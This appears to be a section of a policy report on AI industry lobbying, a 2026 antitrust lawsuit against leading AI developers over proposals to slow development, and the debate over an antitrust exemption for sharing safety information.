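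In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, led a successful effort to remove a measure from the defence bill that would have given American buyers priority for its AI chips. Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored the measure, claimed that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it, according to Eastland. A year later three tougher measures survived the same negotiations, after a scandal over Nvidia's links to a suspected Chinese spy had damaged the company in Washington. The scandal probably weakened Nvidia's position more than any argument about AI safety did.

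AI companies sometimes support regulation. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, citing Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI supported the House framework that became known as the FRONTIER Act and was open to the senators' proposed duty of care. Both proposals also involved limits on state laws, so OpenAI's support could reflect concern about safety, a wish for a single set of national rules, or both.

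### Why companies cannot simply agree to slow down

Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing the number of competing teams or having them agree on safer conduct. American antitrust law restricts mergers and agreements between competitors because they can raise prices or make products worse. On 18 September 2026, six days after Dario Amodei called for a slower pace, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI).

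The subscribers allege that the companies made an illegal agreement when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals, and that the agreement would reduce the value of paid subscriptions. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The complaint also cites the employees' July letter as an early sign of coordination. If a court accepted that argument, signing an open letter could become riskier for senior staff.

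The subscribers must prove that there was an agreement and that it harmed them. The companies had publicly committed only to outside evaluators, and Kokotajlo told the Senate that they had not slowed down. But even a weak lawsuit can discourage cooperation, since successful plaintiffs in antitrust cases can collect three times their losses. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) mentioned no ruling in the case by early November.

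Amodei had anticipated the problem, and he asked the government in his essay for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that companies asked Congress and regulators for a much broader exemption, one that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Yet Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said OpenAI's talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind needed no waiver. Those talks seem to have been about sharing safety work, which is legally much safer than agreeing on a pace of development.

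Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* distinguishes between competitors sharing safety information and discussing their development plans. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law. Information about a model's vulnerabilities or a dangerous incident is similar. Discussing release dates, investment in training or the speed of progress brings competitors closer to agreeing how much to offer their customers.

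Current and former officials from both parties doubt that AI companies need an antitrust exemption. Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, said existing law could deal with dangerous products. Stanley Woodward, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet with any AI company that had concerns. The department can review a proposed collaboration in advance and say whether it intends to challenge it. According to Mondaq, such guidance may influence judges but cannot stop private plaintiffs or state governments from suing.

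Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, although many wanted guidance. The Chamber is a business lobby and did not say how many experts replied. One expert cited a 1978 Supreme Court case about an engineers' association that forbade its members to compete on price. The association argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court rejected public safety as a justification for suppressing competition. AI companies would face a similar difficulty if they argued that competition itself was dangerous.

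Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. According to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*, some lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies worry that a waiver would strengthen the largest developers. The leading companies could, for instance, agree on safety standards that only they could afford to meet, or use safety meetings to learn each other's plans. An official or independent observer at every meeting would reduce this risk but not remove it.

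Congress has considered a narrower antitrust exemption. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed letting AI companies share information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year, but the final text had not been published by early December. As Bloomberg described it, the proposal would let companies warn one another about a dangerous model but not agree to stop building it.

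A law that set the same limit for every developer would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a private agreement. American courts generally let competitors lobby together for such a law, even if it would reduce competition. Companies that say they want to slow down but fear an antitrust suit can therefore ask Congress to require a slowdown.
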